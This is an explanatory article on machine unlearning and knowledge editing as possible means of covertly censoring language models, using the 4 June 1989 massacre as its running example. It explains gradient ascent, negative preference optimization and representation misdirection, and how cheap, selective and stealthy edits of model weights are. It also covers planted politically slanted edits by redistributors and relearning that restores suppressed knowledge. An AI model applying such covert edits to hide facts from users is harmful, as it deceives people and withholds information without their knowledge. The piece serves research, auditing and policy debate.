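# Unlearning and knowledge editing as means of covert censorship of language models

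## How a language model holds knowledge and where it can be changed

Machine unlearning and knowledge editing are techniques for changing the knowledge in a language model after its developer has trained it. A language model is the program at the core of a chatbot such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, and it computes what text is likely to follow a given text. Unlearning is meant to make the model behave as if it had never learned some chosen material, such as a private person's address or a recipe for a toxin. Knowledge editing is meant to change the model's answer to one question, such as who is president of a country after an election, without changing anything else. Researchers developed both for purposes that few people would object to, but the techniques work the same way whatever the purpose, so whoever controls a model could secretly use them on information about a massacre or an opposition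 party. Whether that would succeed, and whether anyone outside would notice, depends a good deal on how the model holds its knowledge.

### Learning by predicting text

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It does this by passing numbers that represent the text through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms these numbers using other numbers, called weights. A large model has billions of weights, which start out random and get their values through training.

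In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. At each token the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, and nudges the weights in whatever direction would have made that token more probable. Writing θ for all the weights together, training looks for the θ that makes

−log p(next token | preceding tokens; θ)

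as small as possible on average over the whole collection. Nobody enters a fact at any point. If a model completes "On 4 June 1989, troops in Beijing" with an account of soldiers firing on civilians, it does so because many documents go on in that way, and weights that favour such a continuation predict those documents better.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains this model on sample answers and rewards the responses that people prefer. The model also learns what to refuse at this stage.

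The two stages differ greatly in cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Developers therefore have a strong reason to alter an existing model rather than train a new one. During training, they save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. A checkpoint is a long list of numbers with no record of how they changed, so someone who receives only the last one cannot see which numbers an engineer changed the week before, or why.

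### Why there is no entry to delete

A language model has no separate record of the killings of 4 June 1989 that could be deleted like a row in a database. Training adjusts the same weights for many subjects, so the weights that help produce a sentence about the killings also help produce sentences about Beijing, tanks and the month of June. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) states that there is no clean way to identify a particular piece of information in a model's weights and delete it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds that changing one piece can disturb unrelated knowledge.

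Work reviewed in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) suggests that the feed-forward sublayers, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, are a main place where language models store facts. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, call it simplistic and misleading to think that each fact has its own spot in one of these sublayers. They tested 2,000 simple facts, such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue, in each of two mid-sized models to find which layers had to process the name before the model could answer "German". Usually several layers were needed, often with gaps between them, and for about 80% of the facts a different set of layers also worked. They could not tell whether a model ever uses these backup routes when nobody is interfering with it, but even a route used only when the main one fails would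 make a fact harder to remove.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that different weights support the same fact under different tasks, so an edit that alters the answer to a direct question may leave the fact intact when it comes up in another form.

A model may also be able to infer a fact that has been removed. Even without any direct statement about the 4 June massacre, it may still hold the biographies of exiled student leaders, the arms embargo that European governments imposed on China that summer, and the meaning of "May 35th", a date people in China write to get past censors. It might work out the event from these. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of unlearning, because a fact stays recoverable as long as enough of its supporting knowledge survives. But removing too much of that supporting knowledge leaves the model vague about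 China in the 1980s. The more structure the unwanted knowledge shares with the rest, the harder it should be to remove one without damaging the other. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) set out to test this expectation.

Language models can be designed so that facts are easier to delete. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) examines experimental models that keep facts in an external database. After an administrator deletes an entry, such a model hardly ever produces the deleted answer from its weights alone, so deleting the entry comes close to removing the fact from the model. Ordinary models don't allow this kind of deletion, and the techniques for changing them are workarounds.

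### Retraining, unlearning and editing

The term "machine unlearning" comes from a privacy problem. In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October of that year Google had removed 171,183 links from its search results. Links are easy to remove, but other systems may already have learned from a person's data. In 2015 Cao and Yang proposed in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* that such systems should be able to forget that data quickly and completely. Privacy was one of their several motives; they also wanted to remove data that attackers had planted. The EU's data protection regulation, whose Article 17 gives people a right to erasure, then made the problem urgent.

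The obvious remedy is exact retraining, which means deleting the unwanted examples, known as the forget set, from the training data and training a new model from scratch on the rest. The deleted material then cannot influence the new model's weights. But retraining is expensive, and someone must first find all the unwanted material. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of finding every Harry Potter reference in a trillion tokens. References to 4 June would be no easier to find, since they appear in memoirs, song lyrics, court records and jokes.

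Unlearning modifies a trained model to try to match what retraining would have produced. Liu distinguishes exact unlearning, which must give the same distribution of models as retraining, so that with the same random choices the two results could be identical. Approximate unlearning only has to produce a model that behaves like the retrained one. For large language models, this generally means some kind of further training, with no guarantee of achieving that match. The developer checks the result on the forget set and on a retain set, which contains examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

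As models grew, people wanted more kinds of content removed from them. Copyright holders objected to models that reproduced their works. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) discusses removing knowledge that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. This is a much broader aim than removing a phone number, which is a specific item in the training data. A model assembles its knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule from thousands of harmless sources. Its knowledge of a historical event is closer to this than to a phone number.

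Knowledge editing began as a way to fix models that are wrong or out of date. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, wanted to correct a single mistake without disturbing a model's other behaviour. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, defined the task for language models, and gave changes of heads of state as one reason for editing. Suppose a model with weights θ answers question x with y. The editor chooses a different answer a, which need not be true, and looks for new weights θ′ with which the model gives a in response to x and its paraphrases but keeps its answers to all other questions. In one of their examples, the edit changed the model's answer for the capital of Namibia from "Namibia" to "Windhoek".

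Both techniques can either suppress knowledge or remove it. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, but the model does not state it. Once knowledge has been removed, nobody can recover it from the weights without teaching it to the model again. Bogen and colleagues observe that most methods called unlearning in generative AI target the model's outputs, which means they aim at suppression.

Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, illustrates the first condition. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give correct ones. A model that had lost the knowledge could hardly do that. Elicitation techniques, which get a model to state what it normally withholds, work only if the model still has the knowledge.

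Retraining a model without certain documents is expensive, and it does not guarantee removal of the facts they contain. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) compares models trained with and without particular Wikipedia articles, and finds that a model trained without an article can still predict some of the facts specific to it.

### One question on its way through a chatbot

A chatbot's operator puts instructions, filters and often a web search around the model. Each of these can alter the answer when a user asks, for example, what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989.

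Part of the answer was determined much earlier, by the training data. The developer selects this data, but governments and publishers have already influenced what is available. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often train on, for text from 326 sites subject to Chinese information controls, and found text from 325. They also compared chatbots' answers in the simplified characters of mainland China with answers in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and found signs of censorship's influence in every model they tested. A user who asks about 4 June in simplified characters may therefore get a less detailed account even though nobody at the company chose to provide one. The user would see no sign of this, and the company may not know about it either. A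 developer could also filter out documents on purpose, which would be equally invisible to the user.

Unlearning and editing change a model's weights. The developer controls the weights, and so does anyone else who obtains a copy, changes it and offers the result to the public. Sometimes the changed model refuses to answer, which tells the user that something is off limits. It can also avoid the subject with a fluent answer, such as a paragraph about traffic restrictions in the capital on the day the user asked about. A covert edit is a deliberate, undisclosed change to what a model says about a chosen subject, and it produces no error message when it is made in the weights.

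The next place to make a change is the system prompt, a text that the operator places before every conversation and that users don't usually see. The operator may not be the developer, since many companies build chatbots on another company's model. An instruction to speak of "the 1989 incident" and move on takes a minute to write and requires no technical skill. But it may not work. Bogen and colleagues describe system prompts as a generally imprecise way to withhold content.

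An input filter examines the question before the model receives it. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested five Chinese chatbots with sensitive questions in March 2025. Input filters on four of them, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao, blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" when it was asked in Chinese. The user can see that no answer arrived, but not necessarily what stopped it. DeepSeek's block appeared without any warning, and the researchers had to examine the network traffic to distinguish it from a refusal by the model.

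If the service searches the web, the operator also decides whether to search for this question and which results to pass on to the model. Baidu's chatbot sometimes broke off after announcing its search terms, and DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes broke off after the results came in. Users could see these interruptions, but they would find it much harder to notice that a search index lacked the relevant pages, because the list of sources doesn't show which ones are missing.

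Last, an output filter checks the answer as the model produces it. It is the clumsiest control and the easiest to notice. On DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, Ablove and colleagues sometimes saw an answer begin to appear before an error message replaced it. Baidu's chatbot might show a word or two of a finished answer and hide the rest.

Filtering is more or less noticeable, while a change to the data, the weights or the system prompt can produce an answer that looks like any other. Unlike the other changes, a change to the weights is also copied whenever someone copies the model.

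### What an outsider can reach

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models, run them on their own machine and modify them. Other developers keep the weights on their servers and let people use the model through a website or an API, which lets programs send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. A downloaded copy runs without the service's filters and system prompt but keeps any changes the developer made to the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, distinguishes the effects of the weights from those of the service, but acknowledges that its tests, all run through online services, cannot fully separate them.

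To isolate the effect of a chatbot's filters, a tester would have to run the same weights inside and outside the service. Fortune (2025) ran a small DeepSeek model on a laptop in January and got answers about Tiananmen that the online chatbot would not give. But DeepSeek had made the small model by training another company's model on the outputs of its own, so the two had different weights. The difference in answers may have come from the weights as much as from the filters.

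Black-box access to a model means being able only to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also allows someone to inspect the weights and the model's internal activity, which consists of the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access. If the model is closed, only the developer and the people it chooses to admit have that access.

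Because the weights are only numbers, even white-box access is more useful when an inspector can compare them with those of a reference model. The best reference is the checkpoint from just before the suspected change, followed by another earlier version of the model, then a comparable model from elsewhere. Developers seldom release the intermediate checkpoints that would be most useful. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed. Provenance, a verifiable record of where a model came from and what anyone did to it, would fill part of that gap. An online service may also be running a different model today from the one an inspector examined last month. Attestation addresses this with cryptographic or hardware-based evidence that a stated model is the one actually running.

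## When removing knowledge is censorship and when it is correction

An inspector who discovers that a developer has altered a model's account of some subject still has to decide whether the developer did anything wrong. Developers alter models constantly, and many of the changes are repairs. Covert censorship of a model is a change that meets four conditions:

- A party with control over the model makes the change or orders it.
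- The party chooses the target because somebody disfavours its content, meaning that they would rather people did not learn or believe it.
- The change affects what the model tells its users.
- The party does not disclose the change.

A covert edit can be a correction rather than censorship. For example, an engineer might correct a model's figure for the melting point of tin without announcing the change, but with no wish to hide the old figure from anyone.

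A government has control over a model in the relevant sense if it orders the developer to change the model, but not if it only fills the web with its own version of events, even if models later learn from those pages. The effect on users can be a false answer or a missing one. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) separates "hard" censorship, where a model refuses to answer, from "soft" censorship, where it answers but omits critical elements. Disclosure means that an ordinary user could find out that someone decided how the model should treat the subject, and a visible refusal partly meets this condition.

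The reason for a change is usually the hardest thing to establish. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on its website America.gov. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it told users that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 presidential election, which President Trump wrongly claims to have won. A day later it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." The headline of Weissert's article (2026), *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, states that the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but The Straits Times called it unclear whether the administration had changed any settings. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reported that some users got answers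 while others got refusals. The timing suggests that someone made a decision, but it doesn't show who made it or why.

Refusals can also follow a political pattern without anyone having chosen a target. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta. The board asked ten commercial models to write critical material, such as pamphlets and limericks. The models were much more willing to criticise the authorities in places like Chile and Japan than in Thailand or Saudi Arabia, where the law restricts such criticism. The board could not determine the cause, but suggested that the models might have absorbed bias from their training data or that companies might have weighed their legal risks. Absorbed bias is not covert censorship, because nobody chose to protect the Thai king,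 for example, whereas a company rule to protect him would be covert censorship if it were kept from users.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, define censorship more narrowly, as "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion". This follows the usual sense of the word, which has mainly meant state regulation of expression since the nineteenth century, according to *The Meaning of Censorship*. Their definition would not cover a company founder who has engineers remove information about the founder's own misconduct from a model. But it is wider in one respect, because it does not require secrecy. China published its rules for generative AI in 2023, and a company that obeys them openly still censors in Pan and Xu's sense. Their definition suits a study of what states do to models, while the four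 conditions are better for asking whether someone could change what people learn from a model without their knowing.

### Hard cases

After an election, a developer may edit the model's answer about who is president, usually without announcing it. This is a correction, because the developer is replacing the old answer for being out of date, not because anyone disfavours it. One check is whether the developer would have made the same kind of change if the other candidate had won. That is harder to answer when people dispute the result, because any update then favours one side.

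Suppose a model states that an official took bribes, when in fact the official reported them. Removing this defamatory statement is correction, even though the official wants it gone, because the developer removes it for being false. Someone still has to establish that it is false. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) groups inaccurate information with unlicensed and malicious information as knowledge a model should not possess, and in its account the developer decides what belongs in that group. A developer who deletes a true allegation to placate a wealthy complainant is censoring the model. People can reasonably disagree about allegations that are probably true but that no court has tested.

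**Erasing a private person's data.** The 2014 ruling on the right to be forgotten concerned Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who wanted Google to stop listing information about his past financial troubles. Floridi (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, expects that people may one day claim a "right to be unlearnt" from models as well. A developer who grants such a request applies a rule that anyone can use, and doesn't need to consider what the information says. The case is less clear if the person is a minister who wants to hide a fraud conviction because voters would care about it. Floridi also imagines a chatbot that declines to discuss González's bankruptcy and cites the court's decision as the reason. This discloses the removal honestly, but it also tells every user that there is a bankruptcy to look for.

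Removing a copyrighted novel at the publisher's request is not censorship, because the publisher objects to the copying and would object just as much if the plot were different. How much users lose depends on what the developer removes. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by Cooper and colleagues, distinguishes removing a work's influence from suppressing every output that reflects a concept such as "Spiderman". A model that cannot recite a novel may still be able to summarise and criticise it, but if the model cannot mention the characters, users lose far more than the copied text. A copyright claim can also be a pretext for censorship, for instance if a politician buys the rights to an embarrassing memoir to suppress it.

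A developer who removes pathogen-engineering knowledge from a model objects to the content because people could do great harm with it. The philosopher Kay Mathiesen, quoted in the University of Derby's *The nature of censorship*, defines censorship as limiting access to an expression in the belief that access would be bad. By that definition the removal is censorship, and it is covert if the developer doesn't disclose it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's experiment in filtering information about weapons of mass destruction out of training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports similar filtering for biological threats and describes the method, though the researchers withheld the filtered data as a precaution. In both cases, users can find out which subject is missing.

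A developer who removed the same knowledge secretly would meet all four conditions and still have many defenders, so calling the act covert censorship does not settle whether it was justified. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) avoids this result by reserving "censorship" for politically sensitive content, but then people have to agree on what is political. They also disagree about how much biology to restrict. Developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it is meant to stop, as The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* points out. Anthropic has since loosened some of its own restrictions.

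**Obeying a law against Holocaust denial.** Several European countries make Holocaust denial a crime. A developer who trains a model to comply is following a state's orders to restrict content the state disfavours, which is censorship by Pan and Xu's definition. It is not covert if the developer tells users that it applies the law. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, quoted in Sturges's *Self-Censorship* (2008), allows restrictions on expression that are "prescribed by law". Human Rights Guide's *Online content moderation, censorship and shutdowns* adds that a restriction must be necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it. Reasonable people disagree about whether a ban on Holocaust denial meets these conditions.

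Readers can't always tell from a published law how it will affect a model. It is clear what a ban on Holocaust denial covers, but China's published rules prohibit, among other things, "undermining national unity and social stability". Nobody could tell from those words that a model will leave 4 June out of a history of the 1980s.

Deleting a language model's knowledge of a massacre meets all four conditions if a government orders it, or a developer does it to please one, and neither tells users. The government may well describe the deletion as correcting a false rumour, so the case has to be judged on evidence about the event rather than on the government's description.

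Comparing models does not settle whether a removal is censorship or correction either. *R1dacted* (2025) calls a refusal "global" if comparable models share it and "local" if they do not. Refusals to incite violence are global, while DeepSeek's refusals to discuss sensitive Chinese politics are local. But being shared does not make a refusal right. The models in the Oversight Board's study, for example, shared a reluctance to criticise certain rulers.

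The word "unlearning" is used for nearly all of these cases. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object to this in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*. They would reserve the word for deleting the influence of specified training data. They argue that removing knowledge of a subject serves different and often policy-dependent objectives, and should be called something like suppression or editing. Their usage would at least make clear that someone had chosen a policy.

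### The argument for concern

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, make the most developed case that knowledge editing is dangerous. They argue that editing methods are accessible, affordable, effective and stealthy, that researchers have already demonstrated malicious uses, that platforms for sharing models do not verify changes, and that neither users nor institutions are aware of the problem. Their concern is malicious editing in general, including hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Applied to covert censorship, and extended to unlearning, the argument has five premises:

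1. The methods are cheap.
2. They are selective, so the rest of the model stays the same.
3. They work, in that people who ask about the subject get the answer the censor wants.
4. The changes are hard to notice.
5. Some party has both the access and a motive.

If all five are true, someone is likely to try covert censorship and get away with it, but that would not show that anyone has done so.

Youssef and colleagues note that free software lets people with little programming skill edit a fact within minutes, often from a single example. *DynEdit* (2026), which presents a method for making long sequences of edits, acknowledges that it could make manipulation easier. Supporting the premise requires an estimate of the work needed to change a whole historical episode, including the tests a careful censor would run in several languages. It also requires a comparison with rewriting the system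 prompt, which takes far less effort.

Evidence of selectivity has to come from closely related subjects, where damage is most likely. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard unlearning of hazardous knowledge also degrades legitimate science. *Cascade* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that stronger methods could "selectively suppress benign knowledge". Youssef and colleagues discuss the objection that editing ruins models, since some single edits have made a model collapse and long series of edits have left models unusable. They reply that small changes to the methods prevent the collapses, and that other families of methods seem free of the problem. This gives a censor more assurance about changing a single fact, such as someone's birthplace, than about rewriting the history of a decade.

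To show that a change works, testers have to ask indirectly, in other languages and with elicitation techniques. Shumailov and colleagues argue that even exact unlearning cannot stop a determined user, who can put the missing knowledge back by describing it in the prompt. In their example, a model has never seen the word "bomb" but still knows chemistry, so a user who describes a substance with the right properties may get a recipe. A censor's change can be weaker than a safety team's because it only has to work on people who don't know what is missing. A student who has never heard of a massacre cannot describe it to the model, though a web search could still supply the facts unless the censor controls that as well.

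By "stealthy", Youssef and colleagues mean that an edit leaves unrelated knowledge and general abilities intact, and *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) uses the idea in much the same way. Such a selective edit could still be obvious to anyone who compared the model's answer with an encyclopedia. The claim that edits are hard to notice therefore needs separate evidence about what users notice, what systematic questioning turns up, and what an inspector can find in the weights. Youssef and colleagues expect users who spot a planted error to blame it on the model's ordinary unreliability, which is plausible because models make many mistakes.

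The last premise is about people, so the evidence for it consists of things like government orders, internal records and past conduct.

### Who could do it

The developer has the most control, since it trains the model and usually runs the service. It might want to protect its reputation, its owner's politics or its access to a market. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, mention Elon Musk's announcements that he would "fix" answers he disliked from his company's chatbot, Grok. The announcements show a motive but not secrecy, since they were public.

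A government seldom has a model's weights, but it can give orders to those who do. Pan and Xu explain that China requires companies to pass a security assessment before releasing a chatbot to the public, so officials can refuse a model whose answers they dislike. A government order is harder to keep secret than a developer's own decision, because people in two organisations know about it.

An insider is an employee who changes the weights without the employer's approval. After such a change, the company's public statements about its model would be sincere but wrong.

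A redistributor downloads an open-weight model, changes it and uploads the result. Youssef and colleagues describe one who improves a model's news summaries but also plants edits that favour a political view. The sharing platform does not check whether the advertised training accounts for all the changes.

One objection is that most people use proprietary models such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose weights outsiders cannot edit. Youssef and colleagues reply that journalists and privacy-conscious organisations often run open-weight models themselves, and can pass planted falsehoods on to readers who never use those models. They add that employees could edit a proprietary model. Someone who redistributes an edited open-weight model can reach some people, but probably far fewer than a popular chatbot does. Ball and Hackemann therefore concentrate on developers and states, arguing that those who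 modify models downstream have limited resources and reach.

The objection also relies on the developer's complete control as a safeguard. That is reasonable against outside attackers, but not against censorship, because the censor may be the developer itself or a government it must obey.

### Whether secrecy is the only wrong

On one view, the techniques are neutral and what is wrong is hiding their use. Ball and Hackemann call methods for aligning models "purpose-agnostic tools", and unlearning and editing fit that description too. Users who know about a gap in a model's knowledge can allow for it and look elsewhere. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which describes its own unlearning methods as dual-use, recommends that developers document the forget set, the retain set and the target concept and have them reviewed before deployment. Youssef and colleagues suggest a voluntary badge for publishers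 who declare their edits. This view is attractive partly because people can agree on disclosure without first agreeing on what a model should know, although they may still disagree about whether to publish the forget set.

The other view is that some removals are wrong even when done openly. Suppose every approved chatbot in a country began with a notice that it does not discuss 4 June 1989. The notice would deceive nobody, but a student there still could not learn from a chatbot what happened. Ball and Hackemann count a use of alignment methods as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, and this test does not depend on secrecy. Floridi warns that autocrats could use unlearning for a mass *damnatio memoriae*, the Roman practice of erasing a condemned person from public memory. The Romans often did this openly, chiselling names off monuments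 and leaving the gaps visible.

How much a removal restricts people depends largely on whether they have other sources. If the removal is announced and independent models, books and newspapers are available, a user needs little more than a second search to find the missing information. Ball and Hackemann argue that even complete information about a model does not help much when there is no alternative to choose. Even then, disclosure would let people object to the removal, which they cannot do if they don't know about it.

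## How unlearning takes a topic out of a model

The concern about covert censorship depends on someone being able to take a topic out of a model cheaply, without visible damage to the rest, and thoroughly enough that users no longer get the facts. Unlearning is certainly cheap, but it usually damages some related knowledge. Most methods also hide the topic rather than remove it, though hiding it may be enough for a censor.

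Most methods continue to train the finished model, but with a new objective. They look for weights θ that make

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

as small as possible. The forget loss, L_forget, falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. The retain loss, L_retain, rises if the model also gets worse at the retain set. The developer chooses the number λ, which sets how much the retain set counts. To unlearn the killings of 4 June 1989, a developer might put a few hundred accounts of them in the forget set and ordinary encyclopedia articles in the retain set. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

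### Three forget losses

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the text y after the prompt x. Gradient ascent lowers this probability for the texts in the forget set, by minimising

L_forget(θ) = average of log π_θ(y | x) over the forget set.

At each step the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Cutting a probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss as much as cutting it from near certainty to one in a thousand, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show for a simple classifier that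 an example's gradient stays roughly the same size even after the model has forgotten the example. Because the same weights serve many subjects, the rest of the model deteriorates too, until its answers turn into gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

They observed it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers covering 200 invented authors. In the test of forgetting 1% of those authors, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth training step and then got drastically worse, even with a retain loss. A developer can stop early, but the best step to stop at varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

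Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues propose instead, uses

L_forget(θ) = (2/β) · average of log[1 + (π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β] over the forget set.

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the model gave to the text before unlearning began, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each text counts with a weight

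W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β).

At the start, π_θ equals π_ref, so W is 1. If β = 1 and the probability of a passage about 4 June falls to a tenth of its original value, W falls to (2 × 0.1) / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.18, whereas gradient ascent would still give the passage a weight of 1. At a hundredth of the original probability, W is about 0.02. Passages that the model has unlearned therefore hardly change its parameters, and later updates depend on the retain set and the passages it has not yet unlearned.

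This greatly slows collapse, but collapse can still happen. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple classifier, the weights' distance from their original values grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. The slowdown also depends on β. With β = 0.1, the same tenfold fall in probability only lowers W to about 0.89, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

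Of the methods tested on TOFU, only NPO with a retain loss could forget 10% of the authors and keep most of the model's general ability. Of more interest to a censor, the model then answered questions about a forgotten author with fluent wrong answers in the same style as the true ones. Models trained to reply "I don't know" about the forgotten authors also began to give that reply to commonsense questions, which users would notice much sooner than the wrong answers.

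Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) interferes with the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it to remove knowledge that could help people make weapons. The developer picks one layer of the model and uses

L_forget(θ) = average of ‖h_θ(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of the forget set

L_retain(θ) = average of ‖h_θ(t) − h_ref(t)‖² over the tokens t of the retain set.

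In these formulas, h_θ(t) is the list of numbers the model computes at that layer for token t, and h_ref(t) is the list the original model computes there. The vector u is a fixed random direction, the number c sets how far to push along it, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists. On text about the topic, the layer's numbers move towards a meaningless target, and the later layers can't use them. On other text, the layer's numbers stay roughly the same. Training changes only the weights of that layer and the two before it.

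Li and colleagues tested RMU with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Zephyr-7B, a mid-sized open-weight model, answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and 31.2% afterwards; guessing would give 25%. Its overall score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But its MMLU scores fell sharply in introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to those RMU targeted.

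### What it costs

A single unlearning run takes minutes. *RA²* (2026) reports 103 seconds for RMU and 194 seconds for gradient ascent on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026), which used consumer graphics cards, reports about 8 minutes per topic for gradient ascent and about 15 for NPO.

Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large language model just for comparison, so direct measurements of how much time unlearning saves come from small models. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) timed retraining and unlearning on image classifiers. On one dataset, retraining took 701 seconds, the paper's own method took 60, and the fastest unlearning method took about 8. These timings give only an order of magnitude because other jobs were running on the same chip. The gap must be far wider for large language models, since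 their pre-training takes so much more computation.

Unlearning takes more work than the time for one run suggests, because a developer has to try several settings and then check what the model has lost. Li and colleagues' 3,668 test questions cost over $200,000 to develop, far more than the computing cost. A censor who wanted to suppress only one massacre would need far fewer questions.

Unlearning needs little labelled data. The standard methods used in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) require labels for less than 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas a developer who filters the data and retrains a model has to check all of it.

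The loss of ability is harder to quantify because it depends on the method and on how close the retained knowledge is to the topic. Lee and colleagues removed multiplication and division from a small model and tested whether it could still add and subtract. After RMU, the model had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and 62% on addition and subtraction. Another method, which trains the model to spread its guesses evenly over all possible answers, did better on both, with 1.3% and 80%. Protecting neighbouring knowledge can also take more computation. In its main configuration, the method in *RA²*, which is designed to protect such knowledge, took three times as long as RMU.

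So the premise that the methods require few resources is well supported, at least for mid-sized models. The premise that they are selective holds for the model as a whole but is doubtful on subjects close to the removed topic, where a well-informed user would ask follow-up questions.

### Removed or only suppressed

Li and colleagues looked for the right answers in the internal activity of models treated with RMU and did only slightly better than chance. But since RMU changes just three layers, they conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

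In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only suppresses it. They trained an unlearned model on some of the facts it should have lost, then asked it about others that nobody could guess from those. If the other facts came back, they must still have been in the weights, because the new training didn't contain them. For information learned in pre-training, the test recovered 88% of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning, so the methods of the time were evidently suppressing most of the knowledge.

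Training a model to match the outputs of one that never had the knowledge can make it behave as if it were ignorant while much of the knowledge stays in its weights. Lee and colleagues tested this method under the most favourable conditions they could arrange. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model until its outputs were practically the same as the English-only model's, so that it appeared to have forgotten Korean. When they then trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual one picked the language up much faster.

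*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why retraining can restore unlearned knowledge. A model's internal activity varies a lot along a few directions and a little along many others. Existing unlearning methods mostly change the few dominant directions, and retraining easily reverses those changes. Changes along the minor directions are harder to reverse. In tests on hazardous biology and computer security, a method that targets the minor directions let much less knowledge return.

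An insider or a redistributor who suppresses a topic also risks having somebody restore it by accident, as a newspaper might if it downloaded the model and trained it further on its own archive. The evidence on this is mixed. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Cooper Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data brought hazardous knowledge back almost completely after RMU and one other method. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), however, an edited model did not recover a planted secret after fifty steps of training on text that never mentioned it, but recovered it after one step of training on the secret itself. The earlier result is probably the better guide to what would happen to a historical episode, because a single secret is a much simpler target than a field of biology.

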